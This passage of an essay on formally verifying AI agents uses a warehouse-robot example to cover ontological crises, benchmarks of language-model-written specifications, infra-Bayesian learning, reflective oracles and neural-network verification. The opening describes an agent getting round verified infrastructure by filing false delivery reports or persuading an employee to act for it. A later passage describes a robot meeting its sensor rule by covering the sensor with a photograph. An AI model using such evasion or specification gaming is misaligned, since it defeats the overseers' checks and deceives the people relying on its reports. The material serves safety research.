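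This is a good answer for the supplier, but it proves nothing about what the agent will try to do. An agent that looks for servers to crash can still find ones that nobody has replaced, and Omohundro expects a dangerous transition while older systems remain exposed. It can also do harm without breaking anything. If the robot reports forty deliveries that never happened, each report has a valid format, the verified database stores it correctly, and the supplier sends the wrong stock. An agent might also persuade an employee to act for it, or build machines of its own outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro's long-term plan requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure. Even there, the rules would need a formula for each kind of harm people wanted to prevent.

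### When the agent changes its description of the world

The formulas so far refer to things in one model, such as an obstacle, a gap or a person. An embedded agent that learns may replace that model with a better one in which those things don't appear. Researchers call this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things that a description of the world treats as existing.

Suppose a more advanced warehouse robot plans its own routes under the constraint □(d > 0). At first, its model contains a list of obstacles and their positions, so d is easy to calculate. After retraining, the model divides the floor into small squares and stores the probability that something occupies each one. The new model predicts the warehouse better, but it contains no obstacles and no single number d, so the formula is neither true nor false of anything in it.

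To keep using the formula, someone has to supply a translation f that turns each state w of the new model into a state f(w) of the old one, so that the robot can check the formula on f(w). One translation might count a square as an obstacle when its probability of being occupied is above 50 per cent, which lets the robot drive through a square that has a 40 per cent chance of containing a worker. Another might set the threshold at 1 per cent, which may leave the robot unable to move on a busy day. The original specification doesn't determine which translation is right, because its author never had to consider uncertain obstacles.

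Sometimes no translation is adequate. If the new model puts workers and parked trolleys in a single category, "occupied", the robot can no longer apply a rule that requires more room around people. The new model may also contain cases that the old terms did not cover, such as a worker riding on a trolley that the robot is towing.

The old proof carries over to the translated formula if the robot makes the same choices as before and every change the new model allows translates into a change the old model allowed. If the robot has learned that its brakes are weaker on a wet floor, the new model allows longer stops than any in the old one, and the proof doesn't carry over.

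One way to avoid the crisis is to write the specification in terms of the agent's inputs. "The distance reading stays above zero" keeps its meaning however the robot's model changes. But the robot could satisfy it by covering the sensor with a photograph of an empty aisle, or with anything else that produces a large reading. A specification about the world itself would rule this out, but it depends on a description of the world that the agent may abandon.

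An embedded agent may have to revise its description of itself. The specification "the robot never damages its own computer" is clear as long as the robot's model contains one robot with one computer. If the robot learns that a second machine in the aisle runs the same program, or that part of its planning happens on a server in another building, it needs a new definition of "its own computer."

The simple braking network avoids this because its rule concerns two input numbers and it has no model of the warehouse to revise. Engineers also revise their models and then have to update the robot's proof, but they can ask the owner what "obstacle" was supposed to mean. An agent that translates its own constraint may decide that without asking anyone.

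### Specifications written by language models

Language models now draft specifications, environment models and proofs. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that checking the specifications is the main bottleneck, because only the user can say whether a specification is right. Even a simple request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4.

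Experts can also miss mistakes in a specification. Lahiri discusses one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no elements to break either rule. An automated check found the fault by altering the correct answers to test cases and checking whether the altered answers still satisfied the specification.

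A high rate of successful proofs doesn't reveal whether specifications require too little. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) reports that between 83 and 95 per cent of the annotations that language models wrote for C programs passed verification. That figure measures how often a tool could prove the annotations, and annotations that require almost nothing are the easiest to prove.

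In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the specifications match the intent. They asked language-model agents to write a specification for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The agents wrote the specifications in Verus, a verification tool for the Rust language. Each specification has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each valid input. In the robot's formula, the precondition is that the gap starts above 1 metre.

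Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus so that a specification could run as an ordinary program that accepts or rejects a case. They tested each specification on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong answers, with an average of more than 200 cases per problem. Many of these cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's solutions. An agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem, and its specification had to judge every case correctly.

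| Model | Judged every case correctly | Accepted every valid input and right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The columns differ because some specifications accepted everything they should have but also accepted an invalid input or a wrong answer. The gap is largest for GPT-5.3-Codex, at almost 19 percentage points. The three lowest scores partly reflect trouble with the language, since many of those models' specifications did not compile.

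The most dangerous errors are weak postconditions, which a wrong program can satisfy. One problem required pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. In another problem, the program had to choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. The same model's specification required a rectangle but didn't require the smallest ratio.

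Other errors mainly waste time, because they make proofs fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one postcondition so complicated that it rejected correct answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved the same problem with a simpler one. Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex both omitted the precondition that all but at most one of the given rectangles share a common point. Without it, a verifier may be unable to prove a correct program correct.

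Misunderstanding the problems doesn't fully explain the models' failures. Agarwal and colleagues examined 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and its ordinary code could be tested reliably, and found that it solved 153 of them in Python. Over three attempts at the full problem set, it wrote a correct specification at least once for 76 per cent of the problems, but all three times for only 35 per cent. When asked to judge its own work, it approved 49 of 191 wrong specifications.

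Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so current scores are probably higher. But contest problems are unusually well suited to writing specifications, because they are precise and self-contained, and years of competition have produced hundreds of thousands of hard test cases. Even with that many tests, passing them all doesn't prove that a specification is right. The warehouse owner has no such test cases, only the sentence "never hit anything".

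Inconsistent drafts can still be useful, because they show where a request is ambiguous. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent with the tool, though the study was small and used short benchmark problems. The robot's owner could use the same method to choose between a draft specification that lets the robot reverse into a worker and one that doesn't, without knowing any temporal logic.

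## Modelling an environment that contains the agent

The environment model has to specify how d changes when the robot brakes, because the formula □(d > 0) does not. A proof applies to the real warehouse only while the warehouse behaves in a way the model allows.

### The risk that a proof leaves untouched

Let H be the event that the robot hits something during some period, and M the event that the warehouse stays within the model for that whole period. A collision happens either while the model holds or when it doesn't, so

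P(H) = P(H and M) + P(H and not M) ≤ P(H given M) + P(not M).

The chance of harm is therefore at most the chance of harm given that the model holds, plus the chance that the model fails. A proof limits only the first term. The braking proof makes that term zero, but if the model assumes a dry floor and the floor is wet on one day in a thousand, the bound for a day is 0.001. A weaker proof that allowed a one-in-a-million chance of collision on a dry floor would raise the bound only to 0.001001. The true risk may be much lower, since the robot may not meet an obstacle on the wet day.

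Engineers can reduce P(not M) by making the model more permissive. If the model allows any deceleration of at least 1 metre per second per second, it covers the wet floor. But the robot then needs 2 metres to stop, so it has to brake at every reading of 2.3 metres or less, instead of 1.3 metres or less. In a crowded aisle it may hardly move.

A common objection to the approach is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a model merely makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This second argument is less reassuring, because the accurate model might exist only in the system's parameters, where nobody could audit it or use it in a proof.

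### Realizability

Engineers can write the braking model by hand, but an agent in unfamiliar surroundings has to learn its model. A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses, each giving a probability to every possible sequence of observations. It assigns each hypothesis a prior weight, forecasts with the weighted average of their probabilities, and shifts weight towards the hypotheses that have predicted well.

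Log loss measures how badly a forecast did. If the predictor gave probability p to what then happened, it loses log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for p = 1/2 and 2 bits for p = 1/4. Suppose the true environment h is on the list with prior weight w. The probability ξ(x) that the predictor gives to a whole sequence x is a sum over all its hypotheses, and one term of that sum is w × h(x). So ξ(x) ≥ w × h(x), and taking logarithms gives

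log₂(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/h(x)) + log₂(1/w).

The predictor loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than someone who knew the true environment from the start. If w is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the extra loss is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence. Over a million observations, that averages at most 0.00002 bits each.

If the true environment is not on the list, w is zero and this bound disappears. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the same argument applies to every hypothesis on the list, so the predictor still does nearly as well as the best of them, though the best may be poor. Suppose obstacles block an aisle on a random half of mornings, and the robot considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of a blockage each morning is 1/4 or that it is 3/4. Starting from even odds, each blocked morning triples the odds on 3/4, and each clear morning divides them by three. Whenever blocked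 mornings outnumber clear ones by ten, the robot puts odds of 59,049 to 1 on a false hypothesis. Later the count swings the other way and the robot becomes just as sure of the other false hypothesis, and it keeps switching between them forever. While it is confident in either, it loses about 0.2 bits more per morning, on average, than a forecast of 1/2 would. Its total extra loss typically passes 20 bits within half a year and keeps growing.

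Even with realizability, a limit on log loss does not guarantee safety. A predictor that gives a collision a one-in-a-million chance just before it happens incurs only about 20 bits of log loss, so it can make a fatal mistake and stay within the limit. Good predictions also don't guarantee good actions. AIXI's predictions have bounded loss relative to any computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable, but Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing optimality results for its actions all assume realizability.

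### Why the true environment is usually missing

The warehouse contains the robot's computer, so to store an exact description of the warehouse at one moment, the robot would need room for a full copy of its own memory, plus descriptions of the shelves, the workers and the other robots.

An agent smaller than its environment could still hold a true hypothesis about it, because a description can be shorter than the thing it describes, just as a short program can print a long text. But even if the agent knew the correct physics and starting conditions of its universe, it would have to run that physics forward to get a forecast, and a computer inside the universe generally can't do so fast enough. A Bayesian predictor needs to know what probability each hypothesis gives to each observation, so it can't use a hypothesis whose consequences it can't work out. Researchers call this uncertainty about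 what a hypothesis implies "logical uncertainty".

The environment may also react to the agent's forecasts. Suppose the robot posts a notice each morning saying which of two aisles will be free, and the workers then head for that aisle. The forecast turns out false whichever aisle the notice names. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and then build the road to make the map wrong.

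### Sets of models and worst cases

A hypothesis doesn't have to predict everything. The braking proof's assumption of a minimum deceleration, for instance, is true of many different floors. Imprecise probability theory represents such a hypothesis as a credal set, which is a closed set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. A cautious agent values each action at its lowest expected reward over the set and takes the action with the highest value.

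*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. An agent repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms. Arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process picks both probabilities anew each round. The cautious agent always chooses arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It stays with arm 2 even if arm 1 has paid better for a thousand rounds, because a hostile process could be luring it into switching. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior over the possible probabilities, although a uniform prior would also favour arm 2.

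Caution becomes harder to apply consistently when the agent makes an observation partway through a plan. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, deals with this by attaching a scale λ and an offset b to each distribution μ. The agent values a plan with return f at the smallest value of

λ × E_μ[f] + b

over the set. After an observation, it keeps the part of μ that fits what it saw, and adds to b the return that the plan would have earned in the cases now ruled out.

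Suppose models A and B both give even odds to a wet or a dry floor, and returns lie between 0 and 1. On a wet floor, the robot's plan would have earned 1 under A and 0 under B. The floor turns out to be dry. The plan's value under A is now 0.5 plus half its dry-floor return under A, while its value under B is only half its dry-floor return under B. B remains the worst case, so the robot keeps guarding against B, as it did when it made the plan. If it had ignored the wet-floor returns, it might have started guarding against A and dropped a plan that was still the best by its original standard.

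In another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had no estimate of the probability that the world was risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a fixed one. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than it would under the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

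| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian agent with the right estimate and did far better than one with the wrong estimate. In mostly safe worlds, however, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. A regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing the poorer arm 99 times, each adding 0.4 to the regret. The poorer arm behaves the same in safe and risky worlds, so an agent that sticks to it never finds out whether the other arm is a trap. The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and single-step decisions.

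An agent may also have to learn which credal set is right. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies this as a game of T rounds. In each round the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm, and the learner sees the outcome. The regret is T × V* minus the learner's expected total reward, where V* is the best worst-case value of any arm under the true hypothesis. This compares the learner with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do.

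The paper's simplest learner keeps a set of average outcomes it treats as possible, starting with a small set. It picks the arm with the best worst case over that set and plays it for a block of n rounds. If the block's average outcome falls outside the set, the learner enlarges the set to include it. An average over n rounds is off by about 1/√n, so the total regret over T rounds is roughly n + T/√n. Choosing n = T^(2/3) makes this about T^(2/3). A better algorithm reduces the regret to about √T, so the average regret per round halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

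That algorithm runs in polynomial time, but only for a special case in which the rewards and the constraints on average outcomes are linear. Kosoy and Pathak show that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve them efficiently unless P = NP.

The learner still relies on a form of realizability, because one of its hypotheses must be true. This requirement is easier to meet because each hypothesis can specify much less. Some of the hypotheses in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) cover only one recommended action in each state. Under such a hypothesis, if the agent takes that action, its reward plus a score for the next state will average at least a certain amount, and the other actions can have any outcome. The guarantee is weaker as a result, so a robot that learns "this aisle takes at most ten minutes" can count only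 on finishing within ten minutes, even if the aisle usually takes two.

Sets are also a practical way to include people in a model. A precise model of a worker would be very hard to build and probably impossible to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues instead suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. An assumption such as "workers walk at no more than 2 metres per second" is easy to check against video, though a running worker would be outside the model.

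### Abstractions with bounded error

An abstraction replaces detailed states with fewer, coarser ones. The robot's verifier might divide distance into cells 10 centimetres wide and record only which cell the gap is in. The abstraction is sound if every step the real system can take corresponds to a step the coarse model allows. A safety proof about the coarse model then holds for the real system with no loss of probability.

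Suppose the gap is in the cell from 1.2 to 1.3 metres. The robot covers up to 0.2 metres between readings, so the coarse model has to allow the next gap to be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.3 metres. This includes a drop from 1.29 to 1.00, which is farther than the robot can move in one step. Such impossible steps add up over time and can produce false alarms, in which the verifier reports a collision that could never happen. Narrower cells reduce the problem but require more computation. Halving the cell width in every dimension multiplies the number of cells by 4 if the model tracks two quantities, and by 1,024 if it tracks ten.

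The most ambitious version would derive coarse models from the laws of physics and prove that each one is sound. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that the laws alone don't determine.

A learned model is rarely sound in this strict sense, but it may be approximately right. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the model's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the true probability. One can then simulate the model and the real system side by side so that they diverge with probability at most ε at each step. Over n steps they diverge with probability at most nε, so

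P(harm in reality) ≤ P(harm in the model) + nε.

This guarantee weakens with every step, as does the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound of Dalrymple and colleagues, so a model that is adequate for one delivery may be useless for a guarantee that covers a year.

The condition "whatever has happened so far" is hard to meet with data. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, writes that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume that the data come from a fixed distribution or that the agent has explored every state. An agent that is still learning breaks the first assumption, because the states it visits change as it learns. In his example, a delivery robot trained mainly in one corridor of a warehouse discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use the shortcut and none appear in the training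 data.

Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as the agent moves, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data. He also suggests that an agent keep every model consistent with its data and change its policy only if the change is an improvement under all of them, which is the same worst-case rule used with credal sets. His paper is a research agenda without experiments. The safe policy improvement methods it builds on need a lot of data and work mainly in small settings.

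### When the model must include the modeller

Two robots approach a crossing from different aisles. Each is programmed to go if the other will wait, and to wait if the other will go. If each predicts the other by running a copy of the other's program, the first robot simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on without end, so neither reaches a decision.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) connects this regress to a problem in game theory that Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993. A player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give some positive probability to what the other players actually do. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the optimal responses of a player who is uncertain which of those strategies the others are using. Obvious candidates fail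 because a strategy that does well against everything in a class often has to be more complex than anything in it. If both robots use such a strategy, each is outside the class that the other considers.

In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a solution called a reflective oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does machine T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may itself consult the oracle. For each T and x, the oracle must use a single number q, answering yes if p is below q and no if p is above q. If p equals q, it may answer at random. If T always produces an output, q is the probability that the output is 1. If T sometimes runs forever without output, the oracle may divide the missing probability between 0 and 1 in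 any proportion, and q includes the share given to 1.

The random answers prevent paradox. A machine could ask the oracle whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the answer is consistent. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle gives consistent answers for all such machines at once.

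At the crossing, each robot can now ask the oracle whether the other will go with probability greater than 1/2, then wait if the answer is yes and go if it is no. There are three consistent outcomes: only the first robot goes, only the second goes, or each goes with probability 1/2. The oracle's answers determine which one occurs. This works only if both robots consult the same oracle. If they use different oracles, each robot's oracle could predict that the other robot will wait, and both would go and collide. Consistent beliefs do not guarantee safety even with a shared oracle, because in the third outcome the robots collide a quarter of the time.

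In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to define a class of environments rich enough to contain the agents that reason about it. Wyeth and colleagues later found that this work had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and solved it. Their class contains every computable strategy and the optimal responses to beliefs about the class. In a known game repeated forever, Bayesian players with such beliefs come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. Players who don't know the game can also converge to an approximate equilibrium if they sample a hypothesis from their current beliefs and follow the best strategy for it.

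Wyeth and colleagues also show that all of this is limit-computable. A program can approximate the oracle's answers to any desired accuracy if it runs long enough, but it can never determine how accurate its current approximation is. An engineer who stopped the program after an hour would therefore have no error bound to use in a proof.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Each hypothesis is then a whole universe with the agent inside it, so a robot can use what it knows about its own program as evidence about another robot running the same program. The paper introduces a new kind of oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which reports whether the agent's own predictor gives the next bit b a probability greater than p after history h. The predictor averages over machines that can query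 this oracle, so the definition is circular. The main technical result is that a consistent solution exists. If the universe is one of these machines, the predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

The new oracle leaves out the probability that a machine never produces output, instead of dividing it arbitrarily. However, it requires all agents to share one prior and limits how many questions each can ask per action, so an agent can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Agents with an ordinary reflective oracle can have different priors and plan over an infinite future.

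These results show that an agent can, without contradiction, have a true hypothesis about a world that contains it. They don't give a real robot that hypothesis, because a real robot has neither an oracle nor unlimited time. For the crossing, a verifier would do better to avoid prediction. The engineers could give both robots a right-of-way rule and prove that each obeys it at every step as long as the other has obeyed it at all earlier steps. It follows by induction that both always obey it. Each proof uses only the rule, so neither robot has to model the other's reasoning. But the method works only if someone designs both robots or can at least hold the other one to the rule.

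### Environment models written by AI

Delgrange imagines an agent that meets a blocked corridor and has a language model write a small probabilistic program describing the new situation. The agent sends the program to a verifier, which returns errors for the language model to fix. The verifier can find contradictions in the program and show that it violates the specification, but the agent has to observe the real corridor to find out whether the program describes it correctly.

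*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar loop on software, which is easy to observe. Its agents wrote models of 48 open-source systems, including databases and the programs that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. The models describe the system itself, not its environment, but the same question arises of whether a model matches what it represents. The agents wrote the models in TLA+, a language for describing how a system's state can change, along with invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every reachable state. A program called a model checker then searched each model's states for violations.

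To compare a model with the code, the agents ran the code, recorded what it did, and checked whether the model allowed each recorded step. All 48 models needed repair. When repairing a model, an agent can make it fit the recordings by making it too permissive. In one case, the code overwrote a server's log only when there was a conflict, but the agent's repaired model always overwrote it. This model reproduced the recordings but also allowed a delayed message to erase data that the system was guaranteed to keep. The model checker found the mistake because the erasure violated an invariant.

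On five of the systems, the full procedure was much better than the same language model working without it.

| Method | Conformance to the code | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 70% | 2 |
| Agent with standard TLA+ tools | 75% | 3 |
| Specula | 100% | 62 |

Cheng and colleagues found 249 bugs across all 48 systems, 207 of them new. A full check took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57. But only 47.5 per cent of the apparent bugs that the agents tried to reproduce in the real code were real. Another 48.8 per cent came from faults in the models or the invariants, even though the models had already passed the comparison with the recordings.

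A false alarm of this kind wastes time, but checking it against the real code exposes it. The opposite error, where the code can do something that the model doesn't allow, is more dangerous for a proof. If no recording contains that behaviour, the model checker finds nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues accept that their models may differ from the code in ways they did not catch, and offer no formal guarantee. This matters little for finding bugs, since each confirmed bug is useful on its own, but a safety proof needs the model to include everything the system can do, and no finite set of recordings can establish that. Checking a model of a warehouse is harder still, because engineers can't rerun a morning with the same workers in the same places.

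In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour missing from the environment models used in Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries. A library's environment includes the programs that call its functions. The proofs are based on fuzz tests that typically call a few functions in one fixed order, so each proof covers every input to its test but not programs that call the functions differently.

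Lim and colleagues illustrate the gap with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The read function should limit each request to the bytes that remain, but it mistakenly uses the total length of the stream. A program that opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes twice will therefore read 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz test reads only once, so the proof that the test never crashes is correct even though the library still has the bug.

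Their alternative is a "verification harness", a program that turns its input into any permitted sequence of calls. Language-model agents extract the rules for permitted calls from the code and documentation, and write the rules about ordering in temporal logic. One rule for the example library is that a program may read only while a stream is open. The rules must be neither too permissive nor too strict. The harness will crash through no fault of the library if they allow reading from a closed stream, and it will hide the bug again if they forbid a second read.

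The agents produced harnesses for 29 of the libraries, with 234 ordering rules in total, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. On average, the harnesses used 89.3 per cent of each library's functions, compared with 22.1 per cent for the fuzz tests. This measure counts only which functions appear, so a test that calls every function once in a fixed order would score 100 per cent. Running the new harnesses as ordinary tests also revealed new bugs.

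Lim and colleagues have released the harnesses as open challenges, without proofs. A prover can check a fixed sequence one call at a time, but to cover sequences of any length it needs an invariant that every permitted call preserves. In the example library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the stream, and the faulty limit breaks it on the second read.

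## Proving properties of a trained network

The warehouse robot's safety argument depends on the single claim that its network outputs "brake" for every reading up to 1.3 metres and every speed up to 2 metres per second. A verifier has to prove this from the few thousand numbers that make up the network.

A network is a function f from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers. The verifier receives a region X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs. It has to either prove that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X, or find an x in X for which it doesn't. For the robot, X is the rectangle of readings from 0 to 1.3 and speeds from 0 to 2. If the network scores both commands and the robot follows the higher score, Y is the set of outputs in which "brake" scores higher than "carry on".

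Much of the research concerns a narrower property called local robustness. For this property, X contains every image that differs from one photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and Y contains the outputs that give the photograph's correct label. A proof of local robustness covers that photograph and nearly invisible changes to it, but not the next photograph the camera takes.

### Bounding the output

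Most of the networks that people verify consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results and a constant to get a number z. It outputs relu(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If the same units were "on" (z above 0) for every input in X, the network would reduce to a linear function on X, which is easy to bound. But different inputs in X can switch on different units.

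The two-unit network f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1) satisfies f(x) ≥ 0 for every x between 0 and 2. This is visible on a graph, where f rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier calculates bounds on the output instead.

The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The first unit's output is in [0, 2]. The second unit's input, x − 1, is in [−1, 1], so its output is in [0, 1]. The difference is therefore between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, a range too wide to prove the property. The difference could only be −1 if x were 0 in the first unit and 2 in the second, which is impossible because both units receive the same x. The method can't rule this case out because it bounds each unit's output separately.

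One remedy is to split the region at x = 1. In the left half, the first unit outputs a value in [0, 1] and the second outputs 0, so f is in [0, 1]. In the right half, the first unit outputs a value in [1, 2] and the second a value in [0, 1], so f is in [0, 2]. Neither interval for f contains a negative number, and the two halves cover every x in the region, so this proves the claim.

Linear relaxation can prove the property without splitting. It bounds each uncertain unit between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Here z = x − 1, so this upper bound is x/2. The first unit outputs exactly x because x is never negative. So f(x) ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is at least 0.

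The line below the unit can have any slope α from 0 to 1, because relu(z) ≥ αz for every such α. With α = 0, the upper bound on f is x, which can be as high as 2. With α = 1, it is x − (x − 1) = 1, which is exact. A program can safely search for the best slope, since every slope in this range gives a true bound.

A zonotope tracks how quantities are related using less computation. It represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared "noise" terms that range from −1 to 1. Here x = 1 + e. The second unit's output becomes e/2 + 1/4 + e′/4, where the new term e′ covers the approximation error. Subtracting gives f = 3/4 + e/2 − e′/4, which is between 0 and 1.5.

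| Method | Bounds on f(x) |
|---|---|
| Plain intervals | −1 to 2 |
| Intervals after splitting at x = 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Zonotope | 0 to 1.5 |
| Linear relaxation with the best slope | 0 to 1 |
| True range | 0 to 1 |

All these methods are sound, as *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) defines the term, because each calculated set contains every value the network can produce. They differ in how far the sets extend beyond those values. In a deep network this excess grows from layer to layer, until even linear relaxation fails to prove true claims.

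Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier bounds the output over the whole region, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the region and tries again on each part. It can split the range of an input, as above, or split on whether a particular unit is on or off. Meanwhile, it searches for a counterexample by nudging inputs towards a violation. Once a branch has fixed every unit as on or off, only linear inequalities remain, which standard algorithms can solve exactly. The number of on-off combinations is finite, so the search always ends, at least if the arithmetic is done without rounding.

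### NP-completeness

With k uncertain units, branch and bound may have to examine 2ᵏ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm is likely to avoid this kind of growth in every case.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause is true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, the unit relu(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such units, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true.

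Inputs between 0 and 1 could falsely indicate a solution, since setting every variable to 1/2 makes all the clause units output 0. A second output therefore sums relu(x) − 2 × relu(x − 1/2) over all the inputs x. This expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, along with every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

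*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes 100 test networks built in a similar way from random formulas, half of which have solutions. Because the designers know the right answers, they can use the networks to find mistakes in the verifiers.

The NP-complete problem is to decide whether a violating input exists. If one does, anyone can confirm it by running the network once. A proof that none exists may be enormous, and if another standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, some true claims about networks have no short proof.

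The result concerns the worst case over all networks, but an engineer has to verify only one. Suppose the braking network has a single hidden layer of 1,000 units. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of on and off, but the network has only two inputs, so each unit switches between on and off along one line in the plane of readings and speeds. A thousand lines divide a plane into at most 500,501 pieces, and each piece is an easy linear problem. Networks with many inputs are often easier to verify when the region X is small, because most units then stay on, or stay off, throughout it.

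How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is built, not only on the function it computes. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark made with Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. It does this by making settled units uncertain. Training can instead produce networks that are easier to verify, though they are often somewhat less accurate.

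### From Reluplex to alpha-beta-CROWN

Reluplex was designed around ACAS Xu, a real collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A prototype of ACAS Xu used 45 small networks to choose its advice. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs describe the distance, direction and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

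These properties are broader than local robustness because each covers a whole range of encounters. But each applies only to a single piece of advice, not to the flight that follows.

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It treats a unit's input and output as separate variables. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it temporarily allows an output that doesn't match the input, then repairs the mismatch. To look for a violation in the two-unit example, it might start with x = 0, a first output of 0 and a second output of 1, which makes f equal to −1. But the second unit's input is −1, so its output should be 0, and repairing it brings f back to 0. If repairs keep undoing each other, the algorithm splits on the unit, checking the off and on cases separately. With the second unit off, f equals x, and with it on, f equals 1, so no violation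 exists. The method is practical because many units never need a split.

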